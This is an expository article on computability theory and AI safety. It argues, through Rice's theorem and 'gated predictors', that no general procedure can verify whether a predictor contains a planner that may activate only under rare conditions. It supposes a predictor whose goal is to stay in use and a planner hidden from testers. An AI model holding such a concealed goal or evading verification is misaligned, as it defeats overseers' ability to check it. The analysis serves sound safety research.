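# What computability theory implies about verifying that a predictor contains no goals

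## Programs, behaviour and what Rice's theorem says

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions an algorithm can settle. It began in the 1930s, when Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that some precisely stated mathematical questions have no general method of solution. Henry Gordon Rice extended that finding to questions about computer programs in his 1951 doctoral thesis, published in 1953. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and answer a question about what it computes, unless the answer is the same for every program.

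Rice's theorem matters to AI safety partly because some researchers hope to build a predictor with no goals of its own. A predictor is a program that takes a question about the world and returns a probability, which could help with forecasting and scientific work. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design and the concern behind it, which is that training can produce goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that the system's stated outputs may not reveal. Anyone relying on a predictor would therefore want to use its answers or its code to check that it contains no goals. Whether such a check can exist depends on what it is checking for and what counts as a check.

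### Two programs, one function

A program is a definite piece of code. Its function is the table of answers it gives: for each input, the output, or a blank if the program runs forever on that input. Many different programs can share one function. Here are two that add up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
sum_by_loop(n):
    total = 0
    for i from 1 to n:
        total = total + i
    return total

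sum_by_formula(n):
    return n * (n + 1) / 2
```

A loop that adds the integers from 1 to n and the formula n(n+1)/2 both return 5,050 when n is 100. The loop performs a hundred additions, while the formula uses one addition, one multiplication and one division. Someone who could only enter numbers and read the results could not tell which program was running.

A property of programs is *behavioural* (computability theorists say extensional) if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. "Returns 5,050 on input 100" is behavioural, and so is "returns an even number on some input". A *mechanism property*, or intensional property, can differ between two programs that compute the same function. "Contains a loop" is one, since `sum_by_loop` has it and `sum_by_formula` lacks it. Running time is another, because the table records answers but not how long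 they took.

### The halting problem

Some programs run forever on some inputs. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program halts on a given input. A class of questions is *decidable* if a single algorithm always halts and correctly answers every question in the class. The halting problem is undecidable, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual proof. If a procedure H could decide halting, we could write a program q that takes the code of a program p and uses H to determine whether p halts when given its own code. If H returns "yes", q loops forever; if H returns "no", q halts. When q is run on its own code, it therefore halts if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

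Hamkins and Nenu point out that Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit with this result, contains neither the halting problem nor this proof, and that Turing's machines run forever by design. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Turing did prove that an equivalent problem, whether a program ever prints a given symbol, is undecidable, and for that reason Hamkins and Nenu accept crediting him with some qualification.

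If a program halts, anyone can confirm it by running the program and waiting. A question is *semi-decidable* if a search can confirm every "yes" in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) explains that a question is decidable if one search can confirm every "yes" and another can confirm every "no", because an algorithm can run both side by side until one finishes. Since halting is undecidable, no search can confirm "this program never halts" in every case where it is true.

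### Rice's theorem and its proof

Rice's theorem extends undecidability from this one question to every behavioural property that is non-trivial, meaning that at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) states the result for the sets of numbers that programs list. The version for functions has essentially the same proof, a reduction showing that anyone who could decide the property could also decide halting.

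Let P be a non-trivial behavioural property, and let Silent be a program that loops forever on every input, so its table is blank. Assume that Silent lacks P. (If Silent has P, we can use the property "lacks P" instead. It is also behavioural and non-trivial, and an algorithm that decides one property decides the other if we reverse its answers.) Because P is non-trivial, some program Y has it. Suppose that an algorithm D decides P for every program, and let A be any program and x any input.

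1. Write a new program T. On any input n, T first runs A on x and throws the result away. Then T runs Y on n and returns whatever Y returns.
2. If A halts on x, T always reaches its second instruction and gives Y's answer on every input. T and Y compute the same function.
3. If A never halts on x, T never gets past its first instruction, whatever n is. T and Silent compute the same function.
4. **P is behavioural.** So T has P if it computes the same function as Y, and T lacks P if it computes the same function as Silent.
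5. Give the code of T to D, without running T. D returns "yes" exactly when A halts on x.

A and x were arbitrary, so D would solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, and therefore D does not exist.

Step 4 uses the behavioural condition, and the argument fails without that condition. Suppose P is the property "has fewer than twenty instructions". Y may have this property, but T contains all the code of both A and Y, so T can be too long to have it even when it gives exactly the same answers as Y. D's output on T would then depend only on T's length, so it would not show whether A halts.

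*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) uses the same step in a very different proof, which starts from polynomial equations. No algorithm can decide in general whether such an equation has a whole-number solution. For each equation, Brossard constructs two programs that search for a solution. If they find one, the first goes on to behave like a program that has P and the second like a program that lacks it. If no solution exists, both search forever. A decider for P would therefore give the two programs different answers when the equation has a solution and the same answer when it has none. Both conclusions depend on the behavioural condition. Brossard confirmed the argument with a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a formal proof.

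Although Rice's theorem rests on the halting problem, a guarantee that predictors always halt and return a probability makes only some questions about them decidable. We can decide whether a predictor's answer to question 7 exceeds one half by asking it question 7. But some properties of its whole table of answers remain undecidable. Take any A and x again, and let T answer question n by running A on x for n steps, returning 1 if A has halted by then and 0 if it has not. T always halts, and it returns 1 somewhere in its table if and only if A halts on x. So no algorithm can decide, even among programs that always halt, which of them ever return 1. Rice proved a parallel result for sets, that no non-trivial property of the sets listed by programs that always halt is decidable.

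### Questions about mechanism

Rice's theorem does not settle whether a mechanism property is decidable. Hadzilacos (2024), in the lecture notes *Rice's Theorem*, warns students about this with examples about Turing machines, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unbounded tape. Whether a machine has exactly 15 states is decidable, because one can count them. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois, also titled *Rice's Theorem*, add the less obvious example that it is decidable whether a machine started on a blank tape uses at most 32 cells of it.

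That second question concerns what happens during a run, but it is still decidable. As long as a machine stays within 32 cells, its situation at any moment consists of its current state, the position of its head and the symbols in those cells. A machine with 193 states and two symbols can therefore be in at most 193 × 32 × 2³² situations, about 27 trillion. After more steps than that, it must have halted, left the 32 cells, or returned to an earlier situation. In the last case it will repeat the same steps forever and never use a 33rd cell.

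Other mechanism properties are undecidable. The Illinois notes list the question of whether a machine, started on the input 0011, ever writes a dollar sign on its tape. Two machines that compute the same function can differ on this, since one might write a dollar sign and then erase it, so Rice's theorem does not apply. The proof instead reduces the halting problem to this question. Any program can be altered by replacing any dollar signs it uses with another symbol and adding an instruction to write a dollar sign just before halting. The altered program writes a dollar sign exactly when the original halts, so an algorithm for the dollar-sign question would again solve the halting problem.

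Whether a property counts as behaviour or mechanism also depends on what the table records. Hadzilacos places "halts on the empty tape" outside Rice's theorem because he defines a machine's behaviour as the set of inputs it accepts, and a machine can fail to accept an input either by rejecting it or by running forever. If the table instead lists the machine's answer to each input, with a blank where it runs forever, the same property is behavioural. The property is undecidable under both conventions, but Rice's theorem is enough to prove this only under the second.

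Anyone applying the theorem to an AI system must therefore show that the property meets the theorem's conditions. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, makes this point about traits such as being contained or being moral, and concludes that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has them.

### What "verify" can mean

People use "verify" for tasks of very different difficulty. The most demanding is to find a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. A weaker one is to find a test that can confirm one answer, yes or no, but may run forever when the other is true. A third is to prove something about one particular program. Rice's theorem rules out only the first.

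For many behavioural properties, a test can confirm one of the two answers. To confirm that a program returns 1 on some input, we can run it on all inputs in rotation: one step on input 0, then another step on input 0 and one on input 1, and so on. If the program returns 1 on any input, this search will eventually find it. No test can do the same for every program that never returns 1. Lecture notes from UC Davis state the general rule: for every non-trivial behavioural property, no test can confirm the answer that is true of Silent, the program with the blank table. This follows from the proof above, because T computes the same function as Silent when A never halts, so a test that could confirm Silent's answer could also confirm that programs never halt. For some properties, such as "halts on every input", no test can confirm either answer. The rule is a problem for safety because "never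 gives a harmful answer" is true of Silent, which gives no answers at all. A search can confirm that a predictor has a harmful answer in its table, but no search can confirm the absence of harmful answers for every predictor without one.

Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about individual programs. Rice noted in 1953, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and halts if it finds one. For more than three centuries nobody could say whether such a search would end, until Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem showed that the machine runs forever. Strictly speaking, "undecidable" does not apply to a single case. If one program only prints "yes" and another only prints "no", one of them gives the right answer about the Fermat machine,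 and the difficulty was to find out which. Likewise, a correct list of answers exists for any finite collection of programs, whether or not anyone can produce it.

Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) produced such a list on a large scale in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. That value, 47,176,870, is the greatest number of steps that a two-symbol Turing machine with five states can take from a blank tape before halting. To find it, the collaboration had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, after an enumeration method had narrowed the field from nearly 17 trillion. They wrote a series of algorithms that each handle a large family of machines. Most of these find a set of situations that includes the starting one, that no step of the machine leads out of, and that contains no halting situation. A machine with such a set can never halt, and the set serves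 as a *certificate*, a proof or check that establishes a property of one particular program. None of the algorithms could settle the last thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them enters its endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The proof assistant Coq checked the whole argument.

So the undecidability of halting did not prevent a complete answer for every one of these machines. This does not mean a proof can always be found. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a machine with 748 states that halts if and only if Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, contains a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if set theory is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever. Among machines with only six states, the collaboration has already found some whose halting they believe is mathematically hard to settle.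 The effort needed to produce a certificate depends heavily on the program, and Rice's theorem gives no way to estimate it.

### Optimizers and exact predictors

Many safety researchers define the property that matters for a goal-free predictor by how a program works internally rather than by its behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans or similar for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. A program that plays chess by comparing possible sequences of moves and picking the one with the best score is an optimizer in this sense. So is the training procedure for a neural network, which searches through possible settings of the network for ones with low error. The trained network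 may or may not be an optimizer.

Hubinger and colleagues hold that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no search and represents no objective. The person who designed the cap did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with the "behavioural objective", the goal an observer would infer from a system's behaviour alone. Every system has one, even if it is only the trivial goal of doing whatever the system does, so having a behavioural objective is not evidence that a system runs a search.

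The example comes from Filan's blog post *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, which credits it to Abram Demski. Filan was arguing against definitions on which a system optimises a quantity if that quantity would be much lower without the system. By that standard, Filan's liver would be optimising Filan's bank balance, since Filan couldn't earn money without a working liver. Filan wanted a definition that one could check from source code without running the program, but in a later review of the post knew of none that avoided the counterexamples. "Searches", "objective" and "represents" would all need exact meanings before a claim that some algorithm can or cannot detect an optimiser could be true or false, and different definitions may well give different results.

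A *planner*, the formal stand-in for "an agent inside", is a part of a program that searches possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it represents. A program is *goal-free* if it contains no planner, under whichever definition of planner is being used. Other writers define having goals by behaviour, and Rice's theorem may apply directly to their definitions. It does not apply directly to the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, because step 4 of the proof can't be used. That alone does not make planners detectable, because some properties of a program's mechanism are undecidable, such as whether it writes a dollar sign.

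Several arguments about goal-free predictors concern an ideal case, the *exact predictor*. This is a program that answers every question with the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by updating a prior (a probability distribution chosen in advance) on the data by the rules of probability. With a suitable measure of loss, such as squared error, the posterior is the only answer that minimises expected loss. Bengio and colleagues train their Predictor to approximate this posterior and do not expect it to match exactly.

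Being an exact predictor is a behavioural property, and it is undecidable whenever some program can compute the posterior. Suppose E is an exact predictor, and let A be any program and x any input to it. We can alter E so that on question number n it first runs A on x for n steps, then gives E's answer if A is still running and a wrong answer if A has halted. The altered program always halts, and it is exact if and only if A never halts on x. A search can expose an inexact predictor by finding a question on which it disagrees with E, but no search can confirm exactness in every case where it holds. Even a proof that a particular program is exact would not settle whether it contains goals. All exact predictors for the same prior and data give the same answers and therefore share every behavioural property, so if one contains a planner and another does not, they differ only in mechanism.

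## Two predictors with the same answers, one of which plans

Two short programs can both be exact predictors of coin flips and differ only in mechanism. The implications for safety depend on the definition of a goal, because definitions based on structure, on behaviour and on response to change classify the same pair of programs differently.

### Predicting a coin

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias with a uniform prior, meaning that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first flip. After h heads and t tails, the probability that the next flip lands heads is (h+1)/(h+t+2), a formula due to Pierre-Simon Laplace. This is 1/2 before any flips and 4/6, or 2/3, after 3 heads and 1 tail.

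Here are two programs that predict the next flip. (From here on, the letters D and A refer to these programs and not to the ones in the proof of Rice's theorem.)

```
D(h, t):
    return (h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

A(h, t):
    n = h + t + 2
    for k from 1 to n - 1:
        score[k] = expected log score of answering k/n
    return the k/n with the highest score
```

D applies the formula. A has a goal, which is to stay in use. Its developers keep whichever predictor earns the best log score, and A's code has this rule built in. The log score of an answer q is ln q if the coin lands heads and ln(1 − q) if it lands tails, so scores are negative and a score closer to zero is better. If p is the posterior probability of heads, the expected score of answering q is

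S(q) = p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

After 3 heads and 1 tail, p is 2/3 and A compares five possible answers:

| Answer | Expected log score |
|---|---|
| 1/6 | −1.255 |
| 1/3 | −0.868 |
| 1/2 | −0.693 |
| 2/3 | −0.637 |
| 5/6 | −0.719 |

The best is 2/3, which is also D's answer.

A and D agree on every input, so they compute the same function. The slope of S at q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so S has a single peak, at q = p. The fraction p = (h+1)/(h+t+2) is always on A's list, since its denominator is h+t+2 and its numerator is between 1 and h+t+1. A therefore always returns p, as D does.

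Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, derives the same fact in terms of codes. Reporting the winners of many horse races takes the fewest bits on average when each horse has a codeword of length log₂(1/p), where p is its true chance of winning. In Bédard's example with eight horses of very unequal ability, this code averages 2 bits per race, while a code that treats the horses as equally likely to win takes 3. Apart from the units, average message length is the expected log score with its sign reversed, so the true probabilities minimize the length and maximize the score.

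A and D are only guaranteed to agree if A's arithmetic is exact. After roughly a hundred million flips, the scores of neighbouring fractions differ by less than the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, so A could pick the wrong one. It can avoid this by comparing the whole numbers k^(h+1) × (n−k)^(t+1), which rank the answers in the same order as the logarithms. For 3 heads and 1 tail, these numbers are 25, 256, 729, 1,024 and 625 for k = 1 to 5, and the largest, 1,024, belongs to 4/6.

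### What tests and equivalence proofs can settle

A is an optimizer by the structural definition that Hubinger and colleagues use, because it goes through possible outputs and picks the one that scores highest on an objective written into its code. D does no such search. No test of their answers can tell them apart, because they return the same fraction for every h and t. Timing them might, since after a million flips A computes about a million scores while D does a single division. But slowness is poor evidence of planning, because anyone could add a delay to D.

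A and D give the same answers, but only A contains a planner. Containing a planner is therefore not a behavioural property, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it. In this case, reading the code is enough to tell which program plans, although a programmer could disguise both.

We might also try to certify a more complicated predictor by proving that it computes the same function as D, whose single line clearly contains no planner. *Program equivalence*, the question of whether two programs compute the same function, is undecidable in general. It is undecidable even when one of the programs is D, since a program computes the same function as D exactly when it is an exact predictor for this coin. Bédard extends this to a simpler function, proving that no algorithm can recognise every program that computes n + 1.

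As with exact predictors in general, no search can confirm every program that equals D. If the programs might run forever, no search can confirm every difference either. For any program P and input x, we can write a new program that runs P on x and, if P halts, answers as D would. The new program differs from D exactly when P never halts.

These results still allow proofs about particular programs, and the argument from the slope of S proves that A equals D. But that proof does not show that A is goal-free. A hypothetical oracle that correctly answered every equivalence question would not help either, because it would only confirm that A equals D. A program can also be goal-free without being equal to D. For example, a program that returns (h+2)/(h+t+4) uses the same kind of formula with a prior that favours fair coins, and it also contains no planner.

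A proof that A and D are equivalent shows that they share every behavioural property. If none of D's answers is harmful, none of A's is. So someone who believes that goals are a matter of behaviour could accept the proof as settling whether A has goals.

### Goals as patterns in behaviour

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we work out its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its designer intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that if this last strategy reliably predicts much of a thing's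 behaviour, the thing has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense.

Dennett recognised that this might count too many things as having beliefs and desires. We could say that a lectern wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, and so predict correctly that it will not move. The lectern doesn't qualify, because we already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. A chess computer does, because treating it as a player that wants to win lets us predict moves that we could not practically work out from its circuits.

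The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Martians with a perfect knowledge of physics could predict human behaviour without mentioning beliefs. Dennett replied that they would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different movements of fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market. These movements share the intention to buy. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works for a given system is an objective fact.

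A and D behave identically, so the intentional stance works equally well for both and Dennett's criterion must classify them the same way, though it is less clear which way. We can predict the answer 2/3 by treating either program as wanting a good log score, but using the formula takes less effort. Both programs are therefore close to Dennett's thermostat, which he calls about as degenerate a case of an intentional system as could hold our attention for more than a moment.

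Dennett also argued that rich behaviour limits what can be inside a system. A thermostat's mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train just as well. If we give it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, its internal states have to match one particular environment, and it can no longer do those other jobs. A coin predictor takes in two numbers and returns one, so we can infer very little about A or D from this constraint. A predictor that answered questions about the whole world would be far more constrained, but the constraint is that its internal states must represent the world, and an accurate predictor with no planner could satisfy that too.

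*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation by comparing two kinds of description of a system. A device description gives the system's outputs directly from its inputs, and an agent description gives a goal that the outputs serve. Let G be the probability that a weighted mixture of agent descriptions assigns to the observed outputs, and let V be the corresponding probability for device descriptions. If the prior odds are even, the probability that the system is an agent is G/(G+V) by Bayes' rule.

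The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A "device" chose each move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, different devices. An "agent" headed for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured "device" by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured "agent" by over 900 to one. The odds also favoured "agent" when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum 36, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident. The experimenters could make the triangle follow any path, so these results describe the path and not what produced it.

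This approach has to give A and D in the coin example the same probability of being an agent. That probability would depend heavily on the weights an observer starts with, because "return (h+1)/(h+t+2)" and "maximise the expected log score" are both short descriptions. Orseau and colleagues say much the same of the thermostat. They also discuss AlphaGo's policy network, the part of a Go-playing system that proposes moves, which plays well even without its usual tree search. Describing the network mechanically takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So a system can look strongly like an agent without running any explicit search. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent goals, but note that it is unclear whether it is either necessary or sufficient.

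If goals are patterns in behaviour, all exact predictors for the same prior and data have the same goals, or all lack them. A verdict on D therefore also holds for A and every other program that gives the same answers, with no need to inspect their internals. But this view makes Rice's theorem relevant again. If "has a goal" is a property of a program's whole table of answers, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide it for every program. Orseau and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem by judging a finite record of behaviour, which doesn't establish with certainty what the system will do next. *grokking the intentional stance*, a forum discussion of Dennett's view, points out that we can also require an intentional description to predict behaviour in new situations, but that building one that does so reliably takes further assumptions about the system's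 architecture and training.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block uses the example of intelligence to argue that behaviour cannot settle such questions. He defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Two systems could therefore respond identically to every possible input while only one of them is intelligent.

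Block's argument rests on an imaginary machine. A person can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Suppose a large team of programmers lists every one in which one party's contributions are sensible and stores them on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. After each new sentence, it repeats this with the conversations that match everything typed so far. The machine would respond sensibly for an hour whatever the judge typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster"; any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them.

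Block considered the objection that the tape would have to be impossibly long, since even a rough estimate gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, which a merely logically possible machine can refute. To the objection that the machine only works up to a fixed time limit, he answered that people die, so they have a time limit too. A defender of the behavioural view who added that an intelligent system must avoid searches that grow exponentially with the length of the task would concede Block's main point, because that is a condition on internal processing. Psychologism does not require every intelligent being to think as humans do. Block was willing to count Martians with very different mental processes as intelligent, because his argument only needs to rule out one kind of processing.

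For the coin, a lookup table is small enough to build. There are 5,151 combinations of head and tail counts with at most 100 flips, and a program could store the right answer for each. The program would agree with both A and D for up to 100 flips. It searches for the matching entry but does not compare possible answers by how well they score, so it contains no planner under the structural definition.

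Block's conclusion has drawn two replies. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it is unintelligent. Even if this is right about Block's machine, we couldn't use it to tell A from D, which behave alike on every input. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the machine is unintelligent. A program that runs for only an hour can pass through only finitely many states, so an automatic procedure could in principle turn a computer model of a person's mind into a giant table, without anyone writing the replies. The table would be an optimised version of the original program, and McDermott holds that we should grant it whatever mental states we would grant the original.

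If the same reasoning applies to goals, converting A into a table should preserve its goal. But suppose we run A on all 5,151 combinations and store its answers, then do the same with D. The two tables have the same entries, and the same short lookup program can read either. Unless two identical programs can differ in their goals, either A's goal has disappeared or D's table has acquired one. To say that only A's table has a goal, we would have to make having a goal depend on how a program came to exist, and then inspecting the code could not reveal it. McDermott was writing about models of a whole mind and need not hold this view of a coin predictor. The problem does not arise on the structural definition, because A searched while we were building its table, and neither table searches for good answers when it runs.

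### Goals as responses to change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a third kind of definition, in which agents are roughly systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

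They object to the definition in *Agents and Devices* for the same reason. That definition considers only what a system actually does, so it can mistake the rock for an agent because the rock's effect happens to be optimal. They add that when a system has very few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between left and right, describing its behaviour in terms of a goal cannot make the description shorter.

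Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can move left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9. An experimenter changes that probability to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse starts going left, it was going right because of the cheese. The experimenter can then break the link between the mouse's position and getting the cheese. If the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is, it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a systematic version of this procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system under several assumptions, including that every agent in the system learns of each change and responds optimally.

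To test A, suppose the developers stop keeping the predictor with the best log score and instead keep the one that gives heads the highest probability. After 3 heads and 1 tail, the best answer on A's list for staying in use is now 5/6. But A has the old rule built into its code, so it still answers 2/3, as D does. Neither program adapts, so neither is an agent by this definition. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat, which would not adapt if someone changed the heater to cool the room. They also say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning (training by reward) is generally not an agent once training has ended and its behaviour is fixed.

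The classification changes if we include the process that created the system. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Likewise, D and A both count as agents if we include programmers who would have written different code for a different purpose. Kenton and colleagues consider this an advantage, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. But the definition then no longer distinguishes A from D, which is what someone choosing between them needs it to do.

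Another version of A reads the developers' rule from a file instead of having it built in. Under the original rule, it agrees with D on every input. If someone changes the rule in the file to keeping whichever predictor gives heads the highest probability, this version answers 5/6 while D still answers 2/3. By the counterfactual definition, this version is an agent and D is not. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar case, in which training rewards a system for reaching doors that are always red. If the system has learned to seek red things rather than doors, nobody can tell until it encounters a blue door.

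This test can separate the two programs because it adds an input. If the table of answers includes the contents of the file as well as h and t, the new version of A and D no longer compute the same function, and an ordinary test can tell them apart. A predictor that accepts questions in plain language already has such an input, since a question can mention how the developers will judge the answer. But some changes in scoring leave the best answer the same. If the developers switched from log score to squared error, the best answer would still be 2/3, so even a program that responded to the news would answer as before. A program may also fail to respond because it has no goal, or because the news has not reached it in a form it can use.

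Rice's theorem also applies to this wider table, which includes the developers' rule as an input. No algorithm can decide for every program whether its answers ever depend on that rule.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a further problem for Kenton and colleagues' method, which represents the features that an experimenter can change as extra "mechanism" variables. The method does not determine which variables are mechanisms, and essentially the same causal model can be drawn with or without them. The mouse counts as an agent only if the model includes them. The version of A that reads its rule from a file raises the same difficulty. If the file is part of the program, editing it creates a different program, just as editing D's formula would. If the file is an input, A adapts to its contents and D does not.

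## A predictor with a planner that may never run

Rice's theorem does not apply to the property of containing a planner, but another argument could still show that it is undecidable. Moyen and Simonsen (2017), in *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations*, point out that most properties of programs are undecidable because there are uncountably many properties, one for each set of programs, and only countably many algorithms to decide them.

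Counting does not show which properties are undecidable. In the coin example, reading the code was enough to tell A from D because A searches on every input. But if a program contains a search that runs only under some condition, a reader has to work out whether that condition ever holds.

### Making the planner wait for a Turing machine

Take any Turing machine T and start it on a blank tape. The following program, the *gated predictor* for T, contains both of the earlier coin predictors:

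```
gated_T(h, t):
    run T on a blank tape for at most h + t steps
    if T has halted by then:
        return A(h, t)
    else:
        return D(h, t)
```

A longer history of flips gives T more steps. The simulation always stops after h + t steps, and A and D both halt, so the gated predictor halts on every input. A and D also return the same fraction, so the gated predictor returns (h+1)/(h+t+2) whichever of them it calls. There is one gated predictor for each Turing machine, and they all compute the same function as D.

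They differ in whether A ever runs. The gated predictor calls A on every history of s or more flips if T halts after s steps, and never calls A if T doesn't halt. An algorithm that could decide whether A ever runs would therefore also decide whether an arbitrary machine halts from a blank tape. That version of the halting problem is undecidable too, because we can build any input into the machine itself.

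So whether a planner ever runs is undecidable, even for programs that always halt and that we know are exact predictors. Proving that a gated predictor computes the same function as D doesn't help, because every gated predictor does.

This argument treats the planner as running when the program reaches A's code. But T could itself be a planner, such as a machine that looks for good chess moves, in which case simulating it would run a search even if A never ran. We can avoid this by replacing the Turing machine with a polynomial equation of the kind in Brossard's proof, since whether such equations have whole-number solutions is also undecidable. A predictor can substitute every combination of whole numbers from −(h+t) to h+t into such an equation and call A if one of them solves it. The numbers it tries are not possible answers or plans, and it does not score them, so this procedure is not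 a planner under the structural definition.

### A machine that halts at step 7

Suppose T has seven states. In each state it writes a 1, moves right and goes on to the next state, and after the seventh it halts. Here is what its gated predictor does on four histories:

| Heads | Tails | Flips | T | What produces the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | still running | D's formula | 4/6 |
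| 4 | 2 | 6 | still running | D's formula | 5/8 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | halted | A's search over 8 fractions | 6/9 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | halted | A's search over 9 fractions | 7/10 |

With 5 heads and 2 tails, A compares the fractions k/9 for k from 1 to 8. In its whole-number version, it ranks them by k⁶ × (9−k)³. The highest value is 1,259,712, at k = 6, and the next is 1,000,000, at k = 5, so A returns 6/9, as D would.

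There are 28 combinations of head and tail counts with at most six flips. A tester could try all 28 and log every instruction without seeing A run, although any history of seven flips would reveal it.

Small machines can run for much longer than this. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the longest-running five-state, two-symbol machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. A predictor gated on that machine uses D's formula until the history reaches that many flips, and A's search from then on. No machine of that size halts later, so a tester could use a single history of 47,176,870 flips to determine whether a predictor gated on any such machine ever runs A's search.

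Nobody knows how long a history to try for six-state machines. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* lists the longest halting run of a six-state machine as unsolved. The current record-holder, found in June 2025 by a contributor called mxdys, runs for far too many steps to write out in digits. The exact length of the longest run also depends on Antihydra, a six-state machine discovered in June 2024. Its behaviour resembles the Collatz problem, which asks whether repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1. Certifying that a predictor gated on Antihydra never plans would require proving that Antihydra never halts.

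Other gates correspond to famous conjectures. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) describes a machine with 4,888 states that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. If we knew the longest halting run for machines of that size, we could settle the conjecture by running this machine one step longer. A tester could use the same number to decide how long a history to try on any gated predictor whose machine has 4,888 states. But no algorithm can compute the longest halting run for every number of states, so there is no general rule for when testers can stop.

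### What a search can confirm

Whether a program ever runs a planner is semi-decidable, because we can run the program on all its inputs in rotation and wait for it to reach A's code. For a gated predictor, we only need to simulate T and wait for it to halt.

Whether a gated predictor's planner never runs is not semi-decidable. A search that could confirm this for every gated predictor whose planner never runs could also confirm non-halting for every T that never halts, which is impossible.

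A proof can still settle a particular case. If T is the Fermat machine from the first section, Wiles's proof shows that the planner never runs.

For some gates, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, provides no such proof. Researchers have built successively smaller machines for which the theory, if consistent, cannot settle whether they halt. Aaronson, in *Three announcements*, reported one by Stefan O'Rear with 1,919 states, and Blanchard and colleagues describe one with 748. The record in the bbchallenge wiki's *Logical independence* fell from 335 states on 11 October 2026 to 215 on 21 October. If the theory is consistent, these machines run forever, because if one halted, a record of its run would prove that it halts. A predictor gated on the 215-state machine therefore never runs its planner, but the theory cannot prove this. A proof requires a further assumption,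 such as the theory's consistency.

### Checking the text and limiting the inputs

It is easier to decide whether a program's text contains A's code, because we only have to read the text. But every gated predictor contains that code, whether or not T halts, so this check cannot separate the predictors that sometimes plan from those that never do. It could also miss a planner that implements the same search with different code.

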